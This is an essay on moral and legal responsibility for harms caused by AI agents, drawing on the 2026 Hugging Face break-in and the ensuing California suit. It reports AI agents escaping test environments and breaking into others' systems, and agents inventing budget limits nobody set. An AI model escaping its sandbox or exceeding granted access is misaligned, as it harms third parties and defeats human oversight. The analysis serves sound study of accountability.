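Robert Morris, who released a worm in 1988, foresaw the kind of harm it would cause but misjudged the amount. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's opinion in his appeal, Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell who wanted to demonstrate how poor the security of computer networks was. He wrote a program designed to copy itself from machine to machine without drawing attention.

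Robert Morris knew that several copies of his worm on one machine would slow it down and eventually crash it, so he made the worm check whether a machine already had a copy. Because he worried that other programmers would block the worm by making their machines falsely answer "yes", he had it install another copy every seventh time it got that answer. He also counted on people switching their computers off every week or two, which would have cleared the copies out. But he badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine, and the copies built up much faster than the shutdowns could clear them.

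Morris released the worm on 2 November, from a computer at MIT so that nobody would connect it with Cornell. It disabled machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with it cost each place between $200 and more than $53,000. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

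The Code's definitions apply to each element of a crime separately, so a person can have one state of mind about entering a computer and another about damaging it. Morris entered other people's machines purposely. He didn't want to crash them and had designed a precaution against it, but he then weakened the precaution to protect his program. He was reckless about the damage if he realised that this was risky, and negligent if he simply miscalculated.

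At his appeal, Morris argued that prosecutors should have had to prove that he intended the damage as well as the access. The statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes a loss of $1,000 or more, and he read "intentionally" as covering both parts. The court rejected this mainly because of how Congress had changed the wording. The 1984 version had "knowingly" before both the words about access and the words about damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with the stricter "intentionally", and put that only before the words about access.

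Congress had also explained that it wanted a stricter word to protect people who stumble into somebody else's files by accident, especially people with permission to use part of a system. Requiring the access to be intentional fully protects them. Congress was not trying to protect people who break in on purpose, whatever they expected to happen next. The court admitted that parts of the congressional record favoured Morris, including a description of the crime as a "malicious damage" felony, but thought they were too isolated to outweigh the rest. Other defendants have since argued that they meant to get in but not to do damage. The legal scholar Orin Kerr cites a 1996 case in which another appeal court rejected that argument.

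All this concerns the wording of one statute, but a related moral idea is that someone who knowingly crosses a boundary takes on the risk of what happens on the other side. This seems right about Morris, who could have prevented all the damage by leaving other people's machines alone. It is less convincing when the result has little to do with the reason for the boundary. For example, a trespasser who accidentally sets off a landslide while taking a short cut across a lawn is hardly as bad as someone who wanted to bury the house.

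### Blame that goes back to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to stop by the time he sees a pedestrian, but people still blame him because he chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers call this way of assigning blame *tracing*. Fischer and Ravizza require that whatever produces a person's action responds to reasons. Tracing allows them to hold the driver responsible for what he does when he is too drunk to respond to any, because he had that kind of control earlier in the evening, when he could foresee where his drinking might lead.

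According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the July break-in. Nobody at OpenAI could have approved each one. Its staff had control before they left the agents to work, when they chose what the agents could reach, who would watch them, and whether an alarm would stop a run automatically.

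In its complaint against OpenAI, California alleges that on 20 September the company detected within minutes that an agent had got out of its test environment, but that no automatic system stopped the run, which continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If the allegation is true, responsibility for those two hours lies with whoever decided that the alarm would not stop the run, or never considered whether it should.

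Tracing blame back to an earlier choice works only if that choice was itself blameworthy, and people may have made it without foresight too. The philosopher Manuel Vargas raised this objection in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). One of his characters, Jeff, decides at fifteen to become a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular with girls. It works, and years later he is a manager who lays off his staff with casual cruelty and doesn't notice how badly he is behaving. He seems blameworthy, but he could not have foreseen those layoffs at fifteen. An engineer who decided in 2024 to reward a model for finishing tasks whatever obstacles it met could likewise say she had no idea that a later model would break into a health portal.

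In *The Truth about Tracing* (2009), Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied that Jeff needed to foresee much less. It was enough that he could have expected becoming a jerk to make him treat some people badly later. This is the distinction between foreseeing the kind of harm and foreseeing the path to it. The engineer could perhaps have expected the model to cut corners, but it is debatable whether breaking into a government website is a case of cutting corners or a different kind of act.

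There is a more radical version of the objection, which Gideon Rosen defended in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004). Applied to the team that never opened the folder, it runs roughly like this:

1. People who cause harm in ignorance are to blame for it only if they are to blame for their ignorance.
2. They are to blame for their ignorance only if it came from some earlier failure for which they are to blame, such as not opening the folder.
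3. Either they knew at that earlier time that they were doing wrong, or they were ignorant of that too.
4. If they were ignorant of it, the same question arises about that ignorance, and so on back.
5. So nobody is to blame unless somebody, at some point, knowingly did wrong.

If this is right, ordinary negligence is almost never blameworthy. In a 1961 essay on negligence, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already given what is probably the best reply. He proposed asking whether a reasonable person would have taken the precaution, and whether this particular person had the ordinary abilities needed to take it. If both are true, "I just didn't think" is no excuse, because she could have thought. On Hart's view, premise 2 is false, and the team are to blame for their ignorance because they were able to open the folder and had good reason to, even if they had not knowingly done anything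 wrong earlier.

Rosen's argument, even if correct, may excuse fewer developers than it seems to. Someone sets the budget for monitoring, approves the test environment and decides how far to loosen the model's safeguards, usually while at least partly aware of the risks. Gervais and Nay add that a developer who could test how its system behaves under stress, and deliberately doesn't, may be guilty of wilful blindness, which the law treats as equivalent to knowledge.

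### A formula for blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who defined intention by what an agent would have done if its act had made no difference, also give a formula for how blameworthy an action is for a bad outcome. The result is a number between 0 and 1. Let *a* be what the person did, *a′* something else she could have done, and *φ* the bad outcome. The first step measures how much more likely she made the outcome:

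δ(*a*, *a′*, *φ*) = max(0, Pr(*φ* if she does *a*) − Pr(*φ* if she does *a′*))

Cost comes in next. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, we don't normally blame Bob for Tom's death, although Bob's sacrifice would have made all the difference. The formula therefore reduces the blame when the alternative would have cost more than what the person did. Here *c* is the cost of an action, and *N* is a number larger than the cost of any of the options:

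db(*a*, *a′*, *φ*) = δ(*a*, *a′*, *φ*) × [*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)] ÷ *N*

The person's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative. Whoever uses the formula chooses *N*, and a larger *N* reduces the effect of cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer starts an agent without running a safety check. This costs nothing and carries a 10 per cent chance of a break-in. Running the check first would have cost 2 and reduced the chance to 2 per cent. Rebuilding the whole test environment would have cost 15 and reduced it to zero. Let *N* be 20.

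| Alternative | Difference in the chance | Reduction for cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the check | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 | (20 − 2) ÷ 20 = 0.9 | 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072 |
| Rebuild the environment | 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 | (20 − 15) ÷ 20 = 0.25 | 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 |

Her degree of blameworthiness for the break-in is 0.072, which comes from the check she skipped. With *N* at 200, the figures for the check and for rebuilding the environment would be about 0.079 and 0.093, so her main failing would be that she didn't rebuild. Two people can therefore agree about every risk and cost and still disagree about what she should have done, because one cares more about the expense.

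A hacker who has an 80 per cent chance of breaking in, and could have stayed at home without giving anything up, scores 0.8. That is about eleven times the developer's figure, but his intention accounts for none of the difference. A developer would also score 0.8 if her agent was 80 per cent likely to break in and she could have prevented it without giving anything up. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention as a separate ingredient of moral responsibility, so this formula alone can't distinguish purpose from knowledge.

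It also matters whose probabilities we use. Suppose the developer had never looked into the risk and believed that the chance of a break-in was 1 per cent without the check and 0.5 per cent with it. On her own figures, her blameworthiness would be 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045, a sixteenth of what it was before. She would be less to blame because she hadn't investigated. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject this result. They would use the probabilities that the person ought to have had, both for a drunk driver who thinks he is safe and for a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it is dangerous for patients with a certain heart condition. That seems right, but somebody still has to work out what a careful developer would have believed, because the formula doesn't determine it.

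The formula gives stranger results for groups. Suppose three reviewers can stop a test if at least two object, and each is certain that the other two will keep quiet. A single objection would change nothing, so each reviewer scores zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example of fishermen who each expect the others to overfish, and they suggest also scoring the group as if it were a single agent. The three reviewers together could have stopped the test, so their joint score is high. The formula doesn't specify how to divide that score among them.

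### Two equally careless laboratories

Two laboratories skip the same check and start the same agent. At one, the agent escapes and shuts down a hospital's booking system. At the other, it would have done the same, but an unrelated power cut ends the run first. The developers at both laboratories acted in the same way.

Most people would be angrier with the laboratory that shut down the hospital's system. Yet most people also think we deserve blame only for what we control, and nobody at either laboratory controls a power cut across town. Thomas Nagel made this conflict famous in *Moral Luck* (1979). One of his examples is a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement, where whether he kills anyone depends on whether somebody happens to be walking there.

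Our reactions differ partly because an accident is usually evidence of carelessness, and we seldom hear about careless people who didn't cause one. But that can't explain why we still react differently when we know that the two laboratories were equally careless. The formula would give them the same score, because it uses only the chances and costs at the time of the choice.

Michael Zimmerman, in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), suggested that bad luck increases the number of things a person is to blame for without making her more blameworthy. Both laboratories are to blame for the test, and the unlucky one is also to blame for the shutdown, but they deserve equally harsh judgement. This view seems the most defensible because it lets us explain what differs between them. The unlucky laboratory owes the hospital money and an apology. Its staff will probably also feel what Bernard Williams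 called agent-regret, the distress of having been the one who did it. His example was a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and naturally feels much worse about it than any onlooker.

A drawback of this view is that we would have to judge near misses much more harshly. Gervais and Nay discuss one way for the law to do that. Legislatures already punish some dangerous conduct whether or not it hurts anybody, and they could likewise make it an offence to run a badly controlled AI system. Both laboratories would then be guilty. Gervais and Nay would keep such offences narrow, since broad ones might discourage useful work.

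### What lawyers made of the 2026 break-ins

The legal debate over the Hugging Face break-in is a rough test of the moral distinction, because lawyers had to say what would have changed if a person had done it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face's systems. An employer is normally liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it took every care itself. When an AI agent does the same thing, Weil wrote, "the law treats it very differently, at least for now".

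The difference is much smaller when the person behind the agent means harm. seldo's blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, which also draws on Weil, compares this to ordering a dog to attack someone. The dog can't form the necessary intention, so the law considers the owner's. An owner who wanted the attack is guilty. That rule doesn't cover an owner who had no such intention, and it wouldn't cover OpenAI.

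Weil's comparison changes two things at once, though. His employee is human and also means to break in, so replacing him with an AI agent removes the only person in the case who intended the entry. A fairer match might be an employee who enters Hugging Face's systems honestly believing they are part of the exercise, and his employer's liability would be far less obvious. So part of the legal difference Weil describes may be due to the employee's guilty mind rather than his being human.

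If OpenAI took the same care over its staff as over its software, its blame should be the same whether an employee or the software caused the harm. The remaining difference is who pays, and the law's position on that is hard to defend. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that people shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. Otherwise a company could shed some of its liabilities by replacing its staff with software, while its victims suffered the same losses.

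Ayres and Balkin would prevent this in two ways. The law could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. And where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, it could require the people who design and run an AI program to behave reasonably, whatever they had in mind. Ayres and Balkin think the law looks into people's actual thoughts mainly to protect their freedom, so that fear of a mistaken verdict doesn't stop them from speaking or acting innocently. That reason doesn't apply to AI programs, because they have no such freedom to protect.

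But humans would face the penalties. Holding a developer liable for carelessness, when a hacker would have to have acted knowingly, is reasonable if the developer has to pay for the damage. It would be much harder to justify if she could go to prison. Ayres and Balkin's two applications, defamation and copyright, are mostly about compensation.

Gervais and Nay defend a related view. They think legal intention has never simply described what is in someone's mind. Judges infer it from conduct and attribute it to companies, and a principal can be bound by deals his agent made without his knowledge. Courts could therefore treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some purposes and attribute it to the people who deployed it, without deciding whether the system has a mind.

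Gervais and Nay propose a different test for criminal law, because punishment expresses blame. They would ask whether somebody knowingly took an unjustifiable risk by deploying the system, even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. They support this with two experiments. In one, AI agents that repeatedly failed almost always tried another approach rather than just retrying the same command. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times, and regularly invented budget limits that nobody had given them. Gervais and Nay think that developers who know of such results can't easily claim that a harmful workaround was a freak event. The experiments are fairly slight, since an AI coding tool designed and ran most of them with little human direction. A developer could also know that agents in general find ways round obstacles without being aware that this particular test might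 let one out.

The officials who would bring prosecutions have been more cautious. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that the FBI had announced no investigation. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", which covers only the top grade of the Code's scale. However, Patel was talking about how to use limited resources, and the innocent person he had in mind was someone whose lawful model had been altered by a criminal. He said little that applies to a developer whose own test gets out of control.

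Former prosecutors disagree about whether the Justice Department could use existing law against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Michael Zweiback thinks the department has statutes it could use. Kiran Raj doubts that a prosecution would work, because the main federal hacking law refers to acting "knowingly" or "intentionally", and no company seems to have told its agents to enter anyone's network.

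Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told The Straits Times that a criminal case would require at least recklessness, which he described as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is closer to the Code's definition of knowledge. Under the Code, a reckless person need only be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which can be far from certain. The team that had seen 2 bad runs in 50 would be reckless under the Code but not under Calo's description.

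British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the hacking statute dates from 1990, and that it is unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

Civil claims look more promising. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, which requires payment even without fault, if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would have to show negligence in the testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has few settled standards of care. Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks they could sometimes do this without examining the model's inner workings. If a self-driving car goes through a red light, for example, a court can reasonably infer that something was at fault. According to the same article, a European Union directive is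 expected to make it easier from December to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software.

Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, said in July that his company would not take legal action for the time being, but public authorities did. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 15 American states told OpenAI in August to keep all its records of the break-in. Senator Josh Hawley opened a congressional investigation. On 16 November California filed a civil suit, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The state is seeking an injunction and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation.

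California's case depends heavily on foreseeability. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models that it knew to be dangerous, with too little supervision, in a flawed test environment. In the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, he calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Both claims are about whether this kind of harm was foreseeable, and neither requires anyone to have guessed how the attack would unfold. If OpenAI knew both that the models were dangerous and that the environment was flawed, it was reckless, not merely negligent, by the Code's definition.

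The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK notes that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has yet tested the allegations. The dates of the incidents will matter, because only those before July could have made the July break-in foreseeable. Calo expects foreseeability to be easier to prove in later cases, now that such break-ins have happened. In August, OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot", so it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape like the one on 20 September.

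## Whether some harms leave nobody to blame

Some developers will have a much better defence than OpenAI. Suppose a laboratory tests an agent for a year, corrects every fault it finds and pays for good monitoring. A hospital then uses the agent to schedule appointments, and it breaks into a pharmacy's files, which no careful person would have expected. The pharmacy has to pay for repairs and feels strongly that somebody should answer for the break-in, but it may have nobody to blame, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

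### Matthias on machines that learn

The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, who started from the way people assign blame for ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, its operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Even a candle has an unwritten manual of this kind. A man who burns his house down with a candle has only himself to blame, unless the candle exploded. The manual matters because it gives the operator control, by letting her predict what the machine will do. Matthias argued that learning machines break this arrangement:

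1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Some machines change the rules they act on while people are using them, in response to what they encounter.
3. So neither the makers nor the operators can predict or prevent some of the things these machines do.
4. So neither has enough control over those things.
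5. So it would be unjust to blame either of them for those things.

We can conclude that nobody is to blame only if the machine isn't to blame either. Matthias doesn't argue for this, because he was interested in human responsibility.

One of his examples is a lift in an office building that learns from the traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average waiting times will eventually get as short as possible. But the lift learns by trial and error, so it will make some errors that even a better programmer would not have removed.

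The step from 3 to 4 is questionable. The manufacturer can't predict that the lift will strand this executive today, but it can predict that a lift like this will sometimes strand somebody. Foreseeing the kind of harm is usually enough for blame, as the Edinburgh manhole case suggested. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, though he calls that a different point. I think it is most of what matters here, because the manufacturer did have control when it decided to sell.

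His argument is stronger if we also accept his claim that modern societies can't do without such machines. If the learning lift is the best one available, its buyers know its faults, and its benefits outweigh those faults, then selling it wasn't wrong, and there may be nobody to blame for the missed meeting.

Most of today's AI agents fit premise 2 less well than the lift does. They usually run on a model that stops changing when its training ends, so developers can test the same model that customers will use. But Matthias's description of neural networks still applies to them. Nobody can look up what a network has learned the way a programmer can look up a rule in an older program. Developers have to infer it from how the network behaves in tests, which cover only the situations somebody thought of.

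### Sparrow's three candidates

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. In its main example, an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The system knows exactly what it is doing. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, and a human pilot who acted on the same reasons would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers whom we could blame instead:

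- **The programmers** are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commanding officer** might be responsible in the way that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for the people whom stray shells kill. Sparrow thinks this comparison works only if the weapon is merely unpredictable. If it really chooses its own targets, the officer would be taking the blame for a decision he didn't control.
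- **The machine** could be to blame only if we could punish it, and punishment requires suffering. We could fine the aircraft, lock it up or destroy it. On Sparrow's view none of this would be punishment unless we would feel we had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow doubts that anyone will ever build a machine that can suffer in this way. Armies would also gain little from one, since they want robots to keep their soldiers from dying, and we ought to mourn such a robot as we mourn a soldier.

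He concludes that sending such weapons to war is unethical. A just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, because we owe an enemy at least that much respect. He accepts occasional accidents, but not a type of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions in battle but are too young to be fully responsible for them. The comparison doesn't entirely help his case, because most people strongly blame an adult who gives a child a rifle, both for recruiting the child and for the killings. Sparrow could answer that the adult has already done wrong before the child fires a shot, whereas an officer who deploys a carefully tested weapon may not have. But then the officer is excused because he and others took care, not because the weapon acted independently.

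Sparrow also holds that when one agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This isn't true of people, since a contract killer acts autonomously and his client is still guilty of the murder. Unlike the client, the officer never wanted the surrendering soldiers dead, so whether he is to blame again depends on what he knew and what precautions he took.

### Danaher's retribution gap

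Compensating the pharmacy is fairly easy. The law could make the laboratory liable without fault, or an insurance fund could cover the cost. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people will still want to punish somebody and will often find no fitting target. When people suffer harm, they look for a culpable person who deserves punishment. Robots will cause more harm as people use them for more things, but they don't deserve punishment because they lack the necessary mental capacities. Their makers often don't deserve it either, since they neither intended the harm nor were reckless or grossly negligent about it.

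Even when the makers are somewhat to blame, Danaher expects their blame to be too slight to match the harm. Large teams build sophisticated robots, and no one member controls the result. If forty engineers each make a small mistake and their robot kills someone, punishing each engineer for that mistake won't satisfy anyone who wants punishment for the death.

Danaher concedes that a strict retributivist, who thinks that people should be punished because and only to the extent that they deserve it, needn't see any gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. The gap is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves. Danaher worries that people might pick scapegoats, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. He also sees an opportunity for those who want criminal justice to be less retributive, because they could offer the public an alternative.

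One way to fill the gap would be to hold senior managers responsible for their robots, as military commanders are for their troops. Danaher illustrates how this can go wrong with the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The United States executed him after the Second World War for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. A rule that strict would ensure there was somebody to punish, even if that person didn't deserve it.

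People might also blame the machine, as Basil Fawlty does in the television comedy *Fawlty Towers* when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher cites a finding by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained its actions. He worries that a company could exploit people's tendency to blame machines by designing robots that attract blame the company deserves.

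### Do people want to punish AI?

Danaher relied mostly on research about how people punish other people. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen studied how people judge machines by giving Sparrow's story about the surrendering soldiers to participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. The participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. This supports Danaher's prediction that people will look for a culprit even where philosophers find none. It also suggests that some people will blame the machine, so the public may not see the gap that philosophers describe.

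Holding something responsible is different from wanting to punish it. In their review *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) found very little research on whether the public wants to punish AI. In the most direct studies they discuss, Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked people about serious harms, including harms in medicine and war. Participants thought the AI was moderately responsible and wanted to punish it. But most were unwilling to give AI systems any assets or independence, which the researchers considered preconditions for punishment, since something that owns nothing can't pay a fine. Participants also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence, and thought it could only reform the system.

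That last result is awkward for Danaher's argument. If people mean by "punishing" an AI system that somebody should correct it, then the laboratory can satisfy them by retraining it, and they have no unmet desire for retribution.

In an experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra, people behaved more vengefully. When a computer program gave players an unfair share of a common fund, they gave up some of their own reward to reduce the computer's. Later they recognised that money means nothing to a computer. Ungless and colleagues suggest that people's impulses may conflict with their considered views. However, cheating in a money game is a much smaller offence than those Lima's participants judged.

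The wish to punish is also difficult to measure. Adam Waytz and colleagues put people through an accident in a driving simulator, then asked whether the engineer should be "punished", the company "punished financially" and the self-driving car "destroyed". Someone may want a dangerous car destroyed without wanting revenge on it, just as a farmer may want to put down a dog that kills lambs.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Simon Romero of The New York Times later reported that people near Phoenix had thrown rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Some of these attacks may have been retaliation for her death, but people also disliked having the vans tested on their streets, and the attackers may have been targeting the company that ran the vans.

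Even a strong and universal wish to punish wouldn't show that anyone deserves punishment. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) goes further and argues that the intuitions behind the wish are unreliable, so they can't justify punishing anybody when there is no clear candidate for blame. We can accept this conclusion without agreeing that the intuitions are unreliable, because punishing a careful developer to satisfy public anger would be unjust on almost any view.

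### Replies to the gap

*Instrumental Robots* describes the problem as two thoughts held together: nobody seems to be responsible for the harm, and it seems somebody ought to be. Critics can therefore deny either thought.

When nobody is to blame for a harm, Daniel Tigard denies that somebody ought to be. Danaher summarises Tigard's reasoning in a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace the harm to a person who is responsible for it, there is no gap. If we can't, and it wouldn't be fitting to hold the machine responsible either, there is still no gap, because it was a mistake to demand a responsible party. Nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when lightning strikes a barn. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard also describes responsibility as a flexible practice that can include new technologies, and he thinks it may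 be appropriate to hold some machines responsible in some ways.

Tigard's dilemma is a good argument against the idea that every harm must have a culprit, but a weaker one against Sparrow, who had a separate reason for wanting a culprit in war, the respect we owe to the people we kill. Lightning isn't a good comparison either, because people decide to use autonomous machines. If Eggert is right that we owe it to one another to leave certain decisions to agents who can care about getting them right, then a victim can object that people arranged things so that nobody would have to answer to her. Her complaint would be against the people who made that arrangement, so there would be somebody to hold responsible.

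Johannes Himmelreich instead denies step 4 of Matthias's argument, the claim that people lack control. In 2019 he argued that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm without controlling how it chooses its targets, because the commander can decide whether to send it. Similarly, the hospital can switch the scheduler off even though it can't control each of the scheduler's decisions. This seems right as an account of control, but it doesn't show that the hospital is to blame, since people can control something and still have an excuse for how it turned out. An officer who deploys a badly tested weapon has no such excuse, and he can't use the weapon's autonomy as one, because he could have decided not to send it. The careful hospital does have an excuse, so the gap in blame remains in its case.

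Some apparent responsibility gaps are cases in which too many people are involved. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes not knowing who is responsible from nobody being responsible. The Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients, illustrates the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, it massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a slow response to accident reports. Investigators found it hard to blame any one person, but several people could have acted differently. Most of the break-ins of 2026 look more like this than like the case of the careful laboratory. Kiener earlier assumed for the sake of argument that gaps exist, but has since argued that AI typically leaves many people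 responsible.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that both sides have made the problem too simple by treating responsibility as one thing. In 2021 they distinguished four gaps, and they regard Matthias as having described only the one about culpability:

| Gap | What is missing | What might help after a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | Clear duties of care, so that careless people can't hide behind the machine |
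| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain to those affected what happened and why | Better records, and tools for understanding the model |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain to citizens how public bodies use such systems | Disclosure rules and independent inspection |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to carry them out | Training, and enough authority to stop a run |

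The remedies in the table are my illustrations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose, more generally, designing both the technology and the organisation around it for "meaningful human control", so that the system responds to people's reasons and somebody understands it well enough to take charge of it. Their distinctions are useful because closing one gap can leave another open. The careful laboratory might fully explain to the pharmacy what went wrong, and the pharmacy would still have nobody to blame. A government department could be entirely to blame for a break-in and refuse to explain it to anyone.

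### Taking responsibility without fault

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Williams observed that other people will rightly try to console the driver by telling him he has nothing to be guilty about, but that they would have doubts about him if he accepted this too easily, shrugged and drove on. We expect the driver to feel agent-regret, which may make him want to do something for the family. He might write to them or go to the funeral, and neither should be taken as a confession.

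It isn't obvious that the laboratory's engineers should feel the same way, because the driver was at the wheel, while they were asleep when their agent got into the pharmacy's files. Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that people who build such systems are nevertheless "morally entangled" with what the systems do. A mother whose small son breaks a neighbour's window will normally apologise and pay for it, even if she was watching him as closely as anyone could. She isn't to blame, but the boy is hers, and a passing stranger would have no reason to apologise. Goetze thinks that computing professionals have a similar connection to their systems and ought to take responsibility for the harm these systems cause. He sees no point in blaming the system itself, and compares doing so to "shouting into the void", in a line that Ungless and colleagues quote.

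Goetze's view explains why we would think badly of a laboratory that proved it had been careful and then stopped answering the pharmacy's letters. But the comparison with parents fits an individual engineer less well. A mother lives with her one or two children for years, while an engineer may have spent a month on one component of a model that thousands of customers use, so it is hard to believe that the engineer is entangled with everything the model does. The company seems a better candidate for that entanglement, particularly since it also takes the profits.

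Maximilian Kiener asked in 2022 whether people can take on responsibility just by saying so. Some statements change what people owe each other. A patient who says "go ahead" makes it permissible for a surgeon to cut her, and a promise creates a duty. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had suggested that a commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did under her command. Kiener rejects this but defends a weaker version, in which a person makes herself *answerable*, meaning that she owes the victims an explanation and a response. She can take on this role even after the harm has happened.

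Kiener's version is more believable. If an innocent man offers to go to prison for a murder, a judge who accepts still punishes somebody who doesn't deserve it. Answering for a harm is different because it doesn't imply that the person deserves to suffer. A company's director can meet the pharmacist, tell her what happened and promise changes, and this has some value even if nobody was at fault.

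Victims may not want a person to take responsibility for harm that a machine caused. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch have proposed that the law should name a "responsible person" who would be liable for an AI system's crimes. Ungless and colleagues discuss this alongside Christina Mulligan's doubt that victims can choose to get satisfaction from someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. Companies might also pay a junior employee to answer for decisions that more senior people made. Someone who takes responsibility can answer to the victim, but mustn't replace the people who are really to blame.

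### Whether the gap is peculiar to machines

Human beings also cause harm for which nobody is to blame, so a lack of anyone to blame may not be the moral difference between an AI agent's break-in and a hacker's. Kenneth Parks killed his mother-in-law in his sleep, and a driver can have a stroke without warning and hit someone. Matthias himself gives an example in which no machine makes a decision. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost.

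Defenders of the responsibility gap say that people don't fully understand or control what AI systems do. Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue in *Find the Gap* that this can't be what sets machines apart, because research on the mind shows that individual humans have very similar problems with their own behaviour. They think the neglected difference is vulnerability. A man who breaks into a pharmacy can feel ashamed, lose his friends and want the pharmacist to forgive him. As far as anyone knows, an AI agent has nothing to lose in its dealings with her.

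We should still expect to find somebody to blame more often when a person causes the harm than when an AI agent does. A person who spends a night getting round a pharmacy's security nearly always knows that he shouldn't, and only something unusual, such as sleepwalking or a mistake about whose system it was, would excuse him. An AI agent can take the same steps without anyone knowing that it is doing something wrong. The conduct is therefore strong evidence of a blameworthy human if a person did it, and much weaker evidence if an AI agent did. This difference in blame wouldn't change the pharmacy's losses or its claim to compensation.

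It is also unclear whether having nobody to blame makes a harm worse. Sparrow thinks it does in war, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs somebody, and leaving such a choice to a machine can spare them a heavy burden. That may be a good reason to let software decide which of two equally sick patients gets the last hospital bed. But it has little to do with break-ins, since staying out of the pharmacy's files would have wronged nobody.

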